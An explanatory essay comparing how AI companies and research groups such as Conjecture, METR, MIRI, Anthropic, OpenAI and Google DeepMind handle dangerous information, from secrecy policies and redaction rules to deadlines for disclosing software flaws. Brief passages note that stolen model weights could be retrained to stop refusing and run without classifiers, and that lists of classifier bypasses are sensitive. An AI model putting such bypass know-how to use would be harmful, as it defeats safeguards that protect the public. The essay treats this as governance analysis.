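# Public commitments by AI companies on handling dangerous information, and how outsiders could compare them

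## What dangerous information AI companies hold, and what a commitment about it would say

Companies that build advanced AI systems hold information that could do harm if it spread. Some of it would help others build more powerful systems, and some would help a person make a weapon or break into a computer network. Each company decides, largely in private, what its staff may publish or tell friends at other firms. An infohazard commitment is a public statement of what dangerous information an organisation will withhold and from whom, who decides, and what happens after a breach. Should AI companies make such statements, and if they did, could an outsider comparing two of them tell which company had made the stricter commitment?

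Few organisations have published a document called a commitment on dangerous information. The large AI companies have published related documents, mainly safety frameworks, rules on redaction (removing passages from a document before others see it) and policies on reporting software flaws. Outsiders comparing the companies have to rely mostly on these, although the companies wrote them for other purposes.

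### The word "infohazard"

"Infohazard" is short for "information hazard", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This definition excludes false information, even when it is harmful. People now often use "infohazard" to mean the information itself rather than the risk. Bostrom did not try to weigh the harms of knowledge against its benefits, so calling something an infohazard does not settle whether anyone should withhold it.

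Three of Bostrom's subdivisions matter to anyone drafting a rule, because a rule that covered only blueprints and genetic sequences would miss two of them. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can exist without any details. A capable team may need only the idea of using fission to make a bomb, or the news that somebody has done it. An attention hazard arises when someone points out the most damaging of the facts that are already public, which saves an adversary from searching for them. Concealment can also create an attention hazard. Liu and Writer (2025), in *Can Knowledge Hurt You?*, describe how this happened with the Smyth report, the general account of the atomic bomb that its makers released in 1945. A few sentences about fission products that hinder further fission disappeared between two public editions. Soviet researchers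 noticed the gap and concluded that the effect was important.

Information can be dangerous in two ways. It can harm the person who learns it, as when a reader halfway through a novel finds out the ending. It can also be harmless to that person but dangerous to others. Liu and Writer give the example of a simpler method of making fentanyl, which somebody published anonymously online in the 1990s. Illegal laboratories adopted it, and it contributed to the present overdose crisis.

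Much of the argument over the word "infohazard" took place on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose topic index, *Information Hazards*, lists posts going back to 2007. In July 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued there that the word should mean only information that a person would rather not hear. He settled on "exfohazard" for information that a society would rather nobody had. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (Ruthenis, 2023) defines an exfohazard as information that is safe for individuals to know but dangerous once widely known, and gives insights into AI capabilities as the main example.

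The new word has not replaced "infohazard". Several people told Yudkowsky that Bostrom's paper was already the common reference point, and that they mostly heard "infohazard" used in the sense of harm to many. That is also the sense in which an AI company could make a commitment to the public. A more serious complaint in the same discussion is that Bostrom's definition is broad enough to cover anything somebody would like to suppress. One participant imagined a church calling a priest's past abuse an infohazard because the news would shake the congregation's faith. An AI company could likewise call an embarrassing test result an infohazard.

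### Five kinds of information

What an AI company holds falls into roughly five kinds, and they behave differently enough that one rule will not fit them all.

A capability insight is knowledge of how to train or run more capable AI systems. For example, a researcher might find that training a model on texts in order of difficulty cuts the cost by a third. This finding fits into one sentence, so anyone who knows it can easily reveal it in conversation.

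AI companies accumulate weapons-relevant knowledge largely as a by-product of safety testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes how companies check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Biologists help write the questions, and evaluators compare the model's long answers with those of experts. In "uplift trials", they measure how much access to the model helps novices. This testing produces well-chosen questions, good answers and notes on where beginners go wrong. Together, these amount to a study guide, even if every fact in them can be found in a library.

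Companies also learn of flaws in other people's software, increasingly because their own models find them. For example, a library website might show one borrower another borrower's loans. The usual practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds the flaw tells the software's maker in private and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline. The deadline exists because, as Liu and Writer point out, a bad actor might soon discover the same flaw. Unlike nearly everything else on the list, software flaws lose most of their danger once users have installed the fix.

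Details of safeguards are dangerous because they show people how to get around the safeguards. An office spam filter that passes any message with "invoice" in the subject line works fairly well until spammers learn the rule. The equivalents at an AI company include details of how its classifiers screen requests for help with weapons, and lists of tricks that have got past them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists such classifiers among its protections.

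The last kind is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company, or retrain it. A thief could train a powerful general model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the stolen copy would run without any classifiers that the company keeps as separate programs on its servers. Because weights are a very large file, they get out through theft or deliberate release, and seldom through conversation.

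### Infohazard rules, information security and trade secrecy

An infohazard rule governs what staff may share. Information security protects against theft, including by employees, and trade secrecy keeps information from competitors. The hypothetical training technique falls under all three. Staff may not describe it at a conference, intruders may try to copy it from the company's servers, and a competitor who learned it would cut its training costs by a third.

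Other information falls under only some of these headings. A company has reason to protect its customer list from thieves and competitors, but the list's spread would not endanger the public. The graded questions about pathogens have little commercial value but could do great harm. A company with good security still needs an infohazard rule, because a firewall can't stop a researcher from explaining a technique in a talk.

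Outsiders cannot tell from a company's silence which of the three motives is behind it. Bostrom counts the loss of intellectual property as an information hazard to the firm, so a company could correctly call a profitable technique an infohazard while its readers assumed it meant a public danger such as an epidemic. Outsiders therefore need to know the reason for withholding, and California has begun to require it. Under Senate Bill 53, in the text given by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers of the most advanced models may redact the safety documents that the law makes them publish. The law names the permitted grounds separately, and they include trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe the character of a redaction and its justification, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the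 full text for five years. The duty to explain covers redactions in the published documents, but not findings that a company never wrote up for the public.

### What a full commitment would answer

For most large AI companies, the closest thing to an infohazard commitment is a frontier safety policy, a published framework for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Such a policy typically sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. When tests suggest that a model is near a threshold, the company promises tighter security for the weights and stronger safeguards on use. In most policies, it also promises to stop if it cannot provide them. METR proposed the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined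 later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies nine common elements in these documents. Eleven of the twelve policies cover the security of model weights, and all twelve cover safeguards on deployment. None of the nine elements concerns what staff may publish or tell people outside the company. The policies can also be weak on the subjects they do cover. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the newest versions from five leading companies sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

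A commitment about dangerous information would have to answer these questions:

- Which kinds of information does it cover, and does it reach general ideas as well as data?
- What is the default for a new finding: may staff share it until someone objects, or must they hold it until someone clears it?
- Who decides, and who can overrule that person?
- Who may receive the information, inside the company and outside it?
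- How long does the restriction last?
- What happens after a breach?
- How can the company change the rule, and will it announce the change?

It is hard to settle who decides what is dangerous, because people disagree about it. Ruthenis observes that one researcher may see a grave hazard in information that another considers trivial. People understand that a personal secret belongs to whoever confided it, but whether information is hazardous seems to be a matter of fact, so a listener who thinks the fear is mistaken may feel free to repeat what they heard. Ruthenis proposes that the listener defer to the person who shared the information, unless the listener already knew it or later discovers it independently. A company needs a similar provision, or its rule will bind only the employees who agree with it.

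A commitment's list of who should receive dangerous information can be too short as well as too long. Liu and Writer cite an example from the researcher Anders Sandberg, in which the operators at Chernobyl ran the test that destroyed the plant without knowing about reactor flaws that the Soviet government knew about. If an AI company knows that a safeguard is weak, the people who most need to hear about it may be the engineers at a rival firm that uses the same one.

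How long a company keeps information secret should depend on the kind of information. Secrecy about a software flaw has a natural end date, but a capability insight stays sensitive until others find it. A reader of Ruthenis's post suggested that someone who would have made the discovery alone a week later should have to keep quiet for only that week. Nobody can calculate such a period exactly, but a company could at least promise to review its decision at fixed intervals. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days, but that requirement probably wouldn't cover changes to an infohazard rule in a separate document.

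### Where the demand came from

The call for written rules is older than most frontier safety policies. In September 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), posted an appeal for an AI infohazard policy, which the *Information Hazards* index lists. She wrote that research meant to make AI safer sometimes turns up ways to make it more powerful. Organisations might already have internal policies for such cases, but as far as she knew they neither shared nor discussed them. Even if each organisation acted sensibly by its own standards, the combined result could be bad. She wanted a public debate to produce agreement, or at least a reasonable range of policies, on which results to publish, whom to ask for advice, and how widely to circulate dangerous results.

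One respondent doubted that a policy written in advance could work, since new insights are almost by definition unforeseen. Kosoy replied that guidelines could still direct attention to the right considerations, such as how much a result contributes to some missing ingredient of powerful AI, how practical it is and how surprising it is. She added that a list of the missing ingredients might itself be an infohazard, and that keeping the guidelines secret for that reason would make them much harder to debate. Others preferred "guidance" to "policy" because nobody could enforce a policy. Conjecture, a small AI company, published its own internal policy in 2022 and said that very few posts had tried to turn the discussion into rules that organisations could follow.

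The sharpest disagreement was over who should write the rules. A critic argued that people worried about AI risk would be unwise to decide what to withhold from everyone else without involving the wider field of AI researchers, whose work was at stake. Kosoy answered that she wanted guidelines for her own research and for colleagues who shared her concerns. She said that the wider field did not share her assumptions, that she considered most of its work harmful, and that it was the group she wanted to withhold information from.

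Her position is consistent for a research group governing itself, but it is much less useful for comparing the large AI companies. They belong to the field she wanted to keep uninformed, and they are unlikely to adopt rules based on her premises. The respondent who distrusted advance policies gave a better reason for outside comparison. If researchers consult senior colleagues before publishing, the most careless person in an organisation can no longer decide for everyone whether to publish. The most careless organisation can still make that decision for everyone, however much the others consult internally.

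## Published rules at small research organisations

Kosoy had asked organisations to show one another their rules for dangerous research, and in July 2022 Conjecture published its own. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) reproduces the company's internal document word for word, apart from one section on security, and adds examples and advice for staff. Kosoy was among those who commented on the draft. Conjecture hoped that publication would make the company accountable, ease its work with other organisations and prompt better policies elsewhere. The policy covers most of what a full infohazard commitment would need to cover, so it is a good test of how much outsiders can learn from a detailed commitment.

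### What Conjecture's policy covered

Conjecture's policy bound employees, interns and collaborators, but did not apply to earlier discussions. It covered only capability insights. Like Kosoy, Conjecture expected safety research to produce some of these insights, in its case research on language models. The policy excluded information that would only hurt the company's reputation, so nobody could properly use it to hide an embarrassing result. To hide other kinds of information later, Conjecture would have to explicitly extend the policy's scope.

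Conjecture listed five things that staff should presume to be infohazards:

- code that trains networks faster
- a new technique that trains networks faster
- a new theory specific enough to lead to such techniques
- the fact that Conjecture has used, built or deployed an already published technique for faster training
- the fact that Conjecture is interested in using or building one.

Even an interest in a published technique is on the list, because revealing it would show rivals which papers a competent team had picked out, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The policy is strict enough that an employee could breach it by telling a friend at another company which paper the team was excited about.

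Beyond these examples, Conjecture gave no test for deciding whether an idea was dangerous. Any new project that could "conceivably" lead to progress in capabilities was supposed to start as secret. Yet Conjecture told staff they could openly discuss an idea with a very small chance of boosting capabilities if it also helped alignment. Almost any machine learning project could conceivably advance capabilities, so in practice the people running the system had to judge where the boundary lay.

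### Levels, lists and the coordinator

Conjecture's staff had to mark each project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, and only members of named groups about a private one. A group might be all of Conjecture, or Conjecture and another alignment organisation. The levels applied to whole projects and code repositories wherever possible, because people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. This meant that harmless details became secret along with the dangerous ones.

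Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, ran the system as "infohazard coordinator". He had access to every secret and private project, and three named colleagues were in line to succeed him in the role. Conjecture wanted staff to have one person to ask when in doubt, and it thought that whoever led the company should know everything it was working on.

Suppose a researcher studying how a model handles grammar notices a change that would make training much cheaper. She asks the coordinator to open a secret project, and he has to agree unless he can show that the case is too complicated to accept at once. Together they go over what the project covers, where information about it already exists, who knows about it and who should. They write an access document listing the people who know and any details those people have agreed to share more widely. Her earlier notes move to a folder that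 only the listed people can open. From then on, she may tell colleagues only that she is working on something secret.

A researcher who wants to bring a colleague into a project consults the project leader and gives every current member a chance to object. The coordinator settles objections and can veto a newcomer even if every member approves. By default, members discuss the project aloud rather than in writing.

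Conjecture also set rules for moving a project from one level to another:

| Move | What the policy required |
|---|---|
| Secret to private | Every project member and the coordinator agree |
| Private to public | Every project member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outside advisers |
| Public to private | Staff should avoid this |
| Public or private to secret | The person proposing it makes the case, and the coordinator (usually with the project leader) agrees |

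Restricting information was therefore much easier than releasing it. This makes sense because a company can publish a secret later but cannot take back what it has published.

Conjecture promised to dismiss anyone who intentionally broke the policy, including senior leaders. Leahy, the coordinator, would decide whether a leak was intentional, and the people who already knew the secret could see how he reached his decision. If Leahy was suspected, the next in line would judge him, possibly with outside help. Conjecture treated mistakes more gently and wanted staff to report them quickly so that it could tighten the rules. It said that nobody would lose their job for raising a concern in good faith unless the leak was particularly egregious. The whole company would discuss the policy every quarter, and project leaders could update their access documents at the same time.

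Conjecture left the section on information security and storage out of the public version of its rules for security reasons. Outsiders can read how staff should talk about a secret project but not how the company protects its files. Conjecture designed the published rules mainly to prevent accidental leaks, and left defence against spies to later policies.

An outsider can learn from these rules, in unusual detail, what is supposed to happen, but it is much harder to find out whether it did. The company keeps its access documents, its choice of levels and its decisions about leaks private, and because its staff tend to talk rather than write, a later investigator would find few records.

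The main exception was the rule about outside advisers, who would have known whether Conjecture had consulted them. In the original post, the company named four candidates, including Yudkowsky, and promised to list the advisers once they had confirmed. A second version on the company's website, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), is dated the same month but names no advisers, although it still refers to a list of trusted sources "above". It also omits a promise that, after some months of trial, the company would write better guidelines for choosing a project's level.

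### The arithmetic of keeping a secret

Conjecture justified its short lists with a calculation. If each of n people independently keeps a secret with probability p, all of them keep it with probability pⁿ. Conjecture calculated this for 30 people. The table adds a five-person project and the range of possible results for 30 people if their lapses are not independent.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | All 5 keep it, if independent | All 30 keep it, if independent | All 30 keep it, possible range |
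|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0 to 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0 to 0.90 |

The top of each range is the case where everyone fails together or no one does. For example, the only real danger might be that a shared chat channel becomes visible to outsiders, which would expose everyone's messages at once. A thirtieth member would then add no risk, so keeping the list short would not help. The bottom of the range is the case where lapses never coincide, so each additional person adds a separate risk.

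Colleagues share training, habits and software, so their lapses probably coincide more often than they would by chance. If so, the formula overstates the chance that a secret gets out. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company "will leak out", but this depends heavily on how reliable people are. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping the secret, Conjecture's own figures give a 74% chance that nothing leaks.

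Conjecture gave no evidence for the three probabilities and did not say what period they covered, though it noted that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If 0.99 were a yearly figure and the years were also independent, the probability that 30 people would all stay silent for five years would be 0.22.

Shortening the list may also make the people on it less reliable. Conjecture warned staff that keeping secrets is emotionally hard, especially at a young company where most people's friends are their colleagues, and that someone who feels isolated is more likely to talk. It considered adding a trusted friend to some projects, who would know the outline but not the technical details. Suppose that cutting a project from 30 people to five made the members lonelier and lowered each one's reliability from 0.95 to 0.90. The chance that everyone kept the secret would still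 rise from 0.21 to 0.59, but the gain would be smaller than if reliability had stayed at 0.95.

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) uses the same reasoning. It reviews how other fields handle dangerous research and makes recommendations to AI companies. In its example, each employee keeps a secret with probability 0.995, so the chance of at least one leak among 500 employees is 92%. For 100 employees, the paper gives the chance of a leak as 60%, but that is the chance that nobody leaks, and the correct figure is 39%.

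### What readers objected to, and what Conjecture reported

Conjecture asked for criticism of its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, and two readers of the forum copy disliked the rule that every member must agree before a project is relaxed from secret to private. One thought consensus was too slow for an organisation that needed to move fast, and wanted a single person to own the decision, perhaps subject to a veto by some number of others. The other pointed out that the more people know a secret, the harder it becomes to relax it. By Conjecture's own formula, if each member independently agrees with probability 0.9, five members all agree with probability 0.59, but 20 members do so with probability only 0.12.

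The reader who objected to consensus also expected the outside advisers to cause delays, having found that a consultation that should take days can take months. The reader suggested that advisers agree in advance to vote within a fixed time, such as a month. The reader also worried about Leahy being the only person who knew every secret. He would have nobody with whom to discuss the company's whole strategy, so the reader thought at least two people should know everything. Because Leahy might also become a bottleneck, the reader proposed that he answer questions about sharing private information the same day, and requests to add someone to a secret project within two days. The original policy set no similar deadlines, which staff could monitor even though outsiders could not.

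Another reader asked Conjecture to report in about six months on how the policy was working, and noted the irony that a report might itself leak something. The closest Conjecture came to reporting was four months later, in a review of its first eight months. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, wrote that the policy was binding on all employees and that many people and organisations had praised it. They added that none had publicly committed to anything similar and that, as far as the company knew, only one had privately adopted such a policy. They did not mention any leaks, how often projects changed level, or whether the consent rule had caused the delays readers predicted. Conjecture does not appear to have published anything further on how the rules worked, so there is no public record of results for the best-documented infohazard policy at an AI company.

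### METR's six levels

METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and AI companies sometimes give it access to models that the public cannot use. It therefore has to keep other organisations' secrets as well as its own. In February 2026 it described the confidentiality policy it had developed for this purpose. The policy covers information that could do little harm to the public, such as METR's funding and its relations with AI companies, so it is not strictly an infohazard commitment.

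METR sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", but has publicly described only the two ends of the scale. The restricted end covers unreleased models, including what they can do, when METR is testing them and which company made them. Only the researchers working on an evaluation may know these things. They refer to the model by a random animal name such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and call its maker "the playful-panda lab". METR shares its own methods and test tasks much more widely among staff, and eventually publishes many of them.

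The level of a document or chat channel appears at the start of its name, so staff do not have to remember it. Software also stops them from sharing a document outside METR unless someone has marked it for sharing. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. In 2022, a reader of Conjecture's policy had similarly argued that staff should rehearse approved statements instead of working out on the spot what an answer might reveal.

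METR also published some of its warnings about easy ways to give away a secret. A meeting title can appear on the screen outside a conference room. An employee who bets on a public forecasting site may reveal inside knowledge. Even a truthful "no" is risky, because if staff deny having access to one company's model but decline to comment on another's, a listener can infer that they have access to the second. Conjecture handled direct questions more openly, telling staff to admit that they were following an infohazard policy and explain why, though it advised them not to bring up the existence of secrets unprompted.

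Under one of METR's published rules, staff may compare AI companies only on the basis of public information. They may point out that a company's safety framework lacks something METR recommends, but outside official communications they should not announce that no company has a model close to performing some task. Outsiders can look for breaches by reading staff members' interviews and posts.

METR cites a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor checks whether an organisation's security controls are suitably designed at a given date, but not whether they work over the following months. METR says it also conducts security tests and audits at least once a year. It keeps an internal log of slips and near-misses, but its account gives no figures from the log, so readers cannot tell how often its confidentiality rules fail. A company considering lending METR an unreleased model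 can presumably ask for more detail and refuse access if unsatisfied.

### MIRI's default of silence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of AI alignment, chose a much simpler rule four years before Conjecture published its own. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

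MIRI's main worry was that nobody could tell in advance where its ideas would lead. It said its work might turn out to resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors cannot mislead the user. Interval arithmetic made computers more trustworthy without making them faster, and in that case the institute ought to publish its work as widely as possible. The work might also turn out to resemble probability theory, which does not by itself enable a computer to recognise a cat but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Publishing it might then speed up development of the systems MIRI feared.

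MIRI concluded that it should delay releases, possibly for a very long time. It accepted that the danger would matter less if existing methods were already close to producing human-level AI, since its ideas would have little time to influence anyone. But its staff disagreed about how close those methods were, and it did not want a policy that was safe only if they were close.

Two other reasons had less to do with danger. MIRI said that its researchers avoided promising ideas when they hadn't yet considered whether publishing them would be safe, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone understood that the discussions would stay private. Both claims rest on the researchers' own impressions. MIRI also considered its early results too confused to help most people, much as Faraday's notebooks were less useful to physicists than Maxwell's equations. It admitted that silence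 had a real drawback, because it would make it harder to work with outside researchers who shared its interests.

MIRI and Conjecture both made secrecy the default for risky work, but they took nearly opposite approaches to sharing it with colleagues. MIRI wanted its researchers to share ideas with one another first and consider the dangers only before a wider release. Conjecture wanted its researchers to consider the dangers at the start of a project and then keep most colleagues out of it.

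MIRI's announcement gives outsiders almost nothing to check. It does not name the people who decide on releases, set a time limit or describe any consequence for a leak. The public has to assume that somebody approved each result MIRI publishes, and when it publishes nothing, its researchers may have found something dangerous, something half-finished or nothing. The rule is strict because it covers nearly everything by default, but only an obvious leak would show that someone had broken it.

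### Proposals for reviewing research before publication

None of these organisations published a method for weighing the risks of a finished paper. In 2023, Wasil and colleagues proposed three tools for this and suggested that companies adapt them to their own structure. The researchers knew of no major AI company besides Conjecture that had disclosed a comparable policy on internal sharing.

The first proposal from Wasil and colleagues is a review board with at least one member each from the company's technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would skim abstracts and let most papers through. They would read the rest in full and advise the company's leaders to publish, withhold or publish with some details removed. Based on how many papers AI companies were publishing at the time, Wasil and colleagues expected a board to choose only three to ten papers for full review. They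 left each company to decide whether the board's advice would be binding.

The model came partly from biology. In 2011 a US government advisory board recommended that scientists remove crucial methods from a paper on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Leading researchers then paused such work for a year while officials assessed the risks, and the journal *Science* eventually published the paper. The board could only advise, and some scientists have said they would have published their own papers even against its advice. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a board made up of a company's employees has a further weakness, because members who know their leaders are eager to publish may fear retaliation if they object.

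Researchers would also complete a questionnaire before any major release. They would imagine that the release has caused a catastrophe (the suggested definition is 1,000 deaths or a billion dollars in losses) and explain what might have happened. If any explanation is at least somewhat plausible, they should consider other ways to release the work. They would also consider whether the finding would help them build more powerful AI, or press them to move faster, if a rival had released it and they didn't have it. This is a good way to expose a capability insight, because researchers who play down the danger of their own result may still recognise how much they would want a competitor's. Another question is whether a limited release, for instance to selected safety researchers, would bring most of the same benefits. Wasil and colleagues warn that people may fill in the questionnaire as a formality,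 or use it to justify a decision they have already made.

The remaining proposal deals with scientists' desire for credit. Researchers who make a risky discovery would write it up, add a statement explaining why they are withholding it, and place both in an encrypted, time-stamped private repository. If another team later published the same finding, the original researchers would release their paper and statement. If nobody did so within a set period, they could choose to publish anyway. Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century when he published his law of springs as an anagram, which established his priority without revealing the law.

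Under this arrangement, the original discoverers would probably have to share the credit, and useful safety findings might reach other researchers late, so Wasil and colleagues suggest letting teams appeal for an exemption. Someone would also have to judge when another team's paper was similar enough to trigger release.

However, the time-stamps would give outsiders evidence that a company had held back a particular discovery, along with the reason it recorded at the time. Conjecture, METR and MIRI do not offer this. Outsiders could compare that reason with what happened after the other team published. If only the company knew what was in the repository, it could release the papers that made it look responsible and keep quiet about the rest. An outside body that held a list of the time-stamps, but not the papers, could at least count how many papers had not been released.

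## What large AI companies say in public about withholding information

The largest AI companies have published nothing as detailed as Conjecture's policy. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI) discuss withholding information in separate places, including statements about research, rules on redacting safety reports, and policies on software flaws.

### Research papers

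Anthropic has made the clearest statement about publishing research. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says that the company generally does not publish work aimed at making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up that progress. Anthropic has also said that it considers no area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and has a formal infohazard review procedure for difficult cases.

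The procedure does not appear to be public. Outsiders do not know who conducts the review, what counts as a difficult case or whether anyone can overrule the result. Suppose an Anthropic researcher finds a way to make training a third cheaper. If the finding has no other use, the company would probably keep it private, judging by its statement. If it also helps explain why models develop unwanted behavior, the company would have to weigh that benefit against the effect of cheaper training, and outsiders could not predict the decision. Even a published paper on cheaper training would not prove a breach, since the word "generally" in the statement allows for exceptions.

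OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research, although it expected to share more work on safety, policy and standards. The charter gave no criteria for deciding which papers to hold back. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware and training method, and cited both competition and safety as reasons. It gave both reasons for the whole list of omissions, so readers cannot tell which one applied to the training method. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

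Google DeepMind has no known public rule on holding back papers, but in April 2025 the Financial Times described an internal one, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release findings that competitors could exploit, or that made its Gemini model look worse than others. One employee said the company had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT, for fear of seeming to retaliate against OpenAI. A person close to Google DeepMind said the company still published hundreds of papers a year and did not block papers on security flaws.

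These reasons are nearly all commercial. The embargo would still delay a capability insight by six months, as a safety rule might. But it gives nobody a reason to stop a paper that is dangerous but has no commercial value, such as one showing which questions about pathogens a model answers best. Managers would also have a reason to block a paper showing that a rival's model is safer, which is close to the abuse that critics of the word "infohazard" feared. The embargo also ends after six months even if the finding is still dangerous.

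Meta, Microsoft and xAI have no known public rule on capability insights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company would need to be careful about what it made open source, but this concerns releasing models more than publishing papers.

### Safety reports

The companies also publish reports on how dangerous their own models are, and they take some passages out first. The most detailed public rule on this is section 3.5 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The rule covers the risk reports that Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. Anthropic aims to keep redactions to a minimum and gives four grounds for making them:

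- legal obligations, such as export controls, national security restrictions and contracts
- intellectual property, including technical details of models and training methods
- public safety, where someone could exploit the information to cause harm
- the privacy of individuals.

Only the public safety ground describes an infohazard. A capability insight would probably fall under intellectual property, because that ground mentions training methods. If Anthropic removed a technique that would let a hostile government build a stronger model cheaply, it could truthfully cite intellectual property, and readers would not learn that it also thought the technique dangerous.

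These four grounds do not limit Anthropic much, because it says its reasons "include but are not limited to" them. The company says it will "disclose the existence of each redaction made in the public version", but it only "aims" to add a brief justification, and warns that this will often be very general. Readers can therefore compare the number of redactions from one risk report to the next, but they may learn little about what was removed.

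Readers also cannot notice a redaction that Anthropic failed to mark. Some of its employees could, since the company promises to share the final unredacted report with at least 200 of them, and in some circumstances outside reviewers would judge the redactions too. The promise to mark redactions applies only to risk reports. Anthropic also publishes a redacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of its safety goals, but the policy includes no such promise for that document.

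Other companies mostly reserve the right to redact without promising to show where they have done it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to redact or summarise its published test results and safeguards, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 allows redactions to protect public safety, national security and intellectual property, and also allows the company to show unredacted versions to government agencies or qualified outside testers.

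Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 comes closest to Bostrom's vocabulary. In it, Microsoft commits to publishing information about a model's capabilities, limitations and risk classification while taking care to minimise "information hazards" and protect commercially sensitive information. OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks also give both safety and commercial reasons for withholding information. Under any of these three frameworks, a company could remove a page about a weak safeguard without telling the public that anything was missing. Where California's Senate Bill 53 applies, the law now requires more than the frameworks do.

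Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 says the company aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities, subject to confidentiality, if a model reaches one of the framework's dangerous capability levels and poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not mitigated. Anthropic makes a related promise about models that could replace the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It would identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, draft recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and share this material with policymakers. Companies seldom say in public who should receive dangerous information, and neither of these two names specific officials.

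Meta has no known public rule on what it redacts from safety reports or how it would mark the gaps.

### Software flaws found by models

Some of the companies say how many days they will wait before publishing flaws in other people's software. Google's best-known rules come from Project Zero, its team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software. Project Zero gives a vendor 90 days to produce a fix, then publishes the details even if there isn't one. Big Sleep, an AI bug-finding project that the team runs with Google DeepMind, joined a trial of a revised version of this policy in July 2025.

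OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline. Anthropic has used a 90-day deadline, but its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter ones for flaws the company reports on or after 1 January 2027.

| | Google Project Zero | OpenAI | Anthropic, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for publishing an unfixed flaw | 90 days | None | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 days for others |
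| Full details once a fix exists | 30 days after the fix, if it came before the deadline | No fixed date | Generally 30 days after the fix |
| Extension | 14 days on request, if a fix will be ready by then | No deadline to extend | 14 days on request, if the maintainer is making progress |
| Flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | May publish without consent | 7 days, with 7 more on request if a fix is under way |

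Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a company warns the maintainers of software used by libraries about a high-severity flaw that exposes borrowers' records. If the maintainers do nothing, Anthropic's target date for disclosing the flaw is 31 March, Project Zero's deadline is 30 May, and OpenAI has no set date. If the maintainers issue a fix on 10 March, Anthropic and Project Zero would both normally publish the full details around 9 April.

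Project Zero's deadline is longer but firmer. It says it "will" publish at 90 days, whereas Anthropic "aims" to meet its targets unless it finds a compelling security reason not to. Anthropic may also depart from them when a flaw affects many projects at once, when a fix is exceptionally complex, or when events are beyond its reasonable control. It promises to explain such changes "as appropriate".

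A deadline of this sort limits how long a company may keep quiet about a flaw, so a shorter one does not necessarily mean more careful handling of dangerous information. It gives attackers less time to find the flaw while users are unaware of it, but the company may publish before a fix exists. Anthropic defended the change in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) by arguing that AI had undermined the old assumptions, because models can help write fixes and different models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. It said it was already seeing more of these rediscoveries. Anthropic acknowledged that the new deadlines could put pressure on maintainers, and said it would supply a fix or workaround with each report where possible. It will also try to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30.

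In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had missed its existing deadline. Some high-severity and critical flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished. It was giving the software's maintainers another 30 days and would start publishing the reports on 1 January 2027. It did not say how many flaws were overdue.

The deadlines also don't cover the time before a company sends its report. According to Anthropic's public dashboard, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws found by its models as of 2 November 2026, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates of known flaws, and Anthropic said that many had not yet gone out because of limited capacity. Anthropic can hold an unreported flaw for months without missing a deadline, although it says it aims to notify maintainers as soon as possible.

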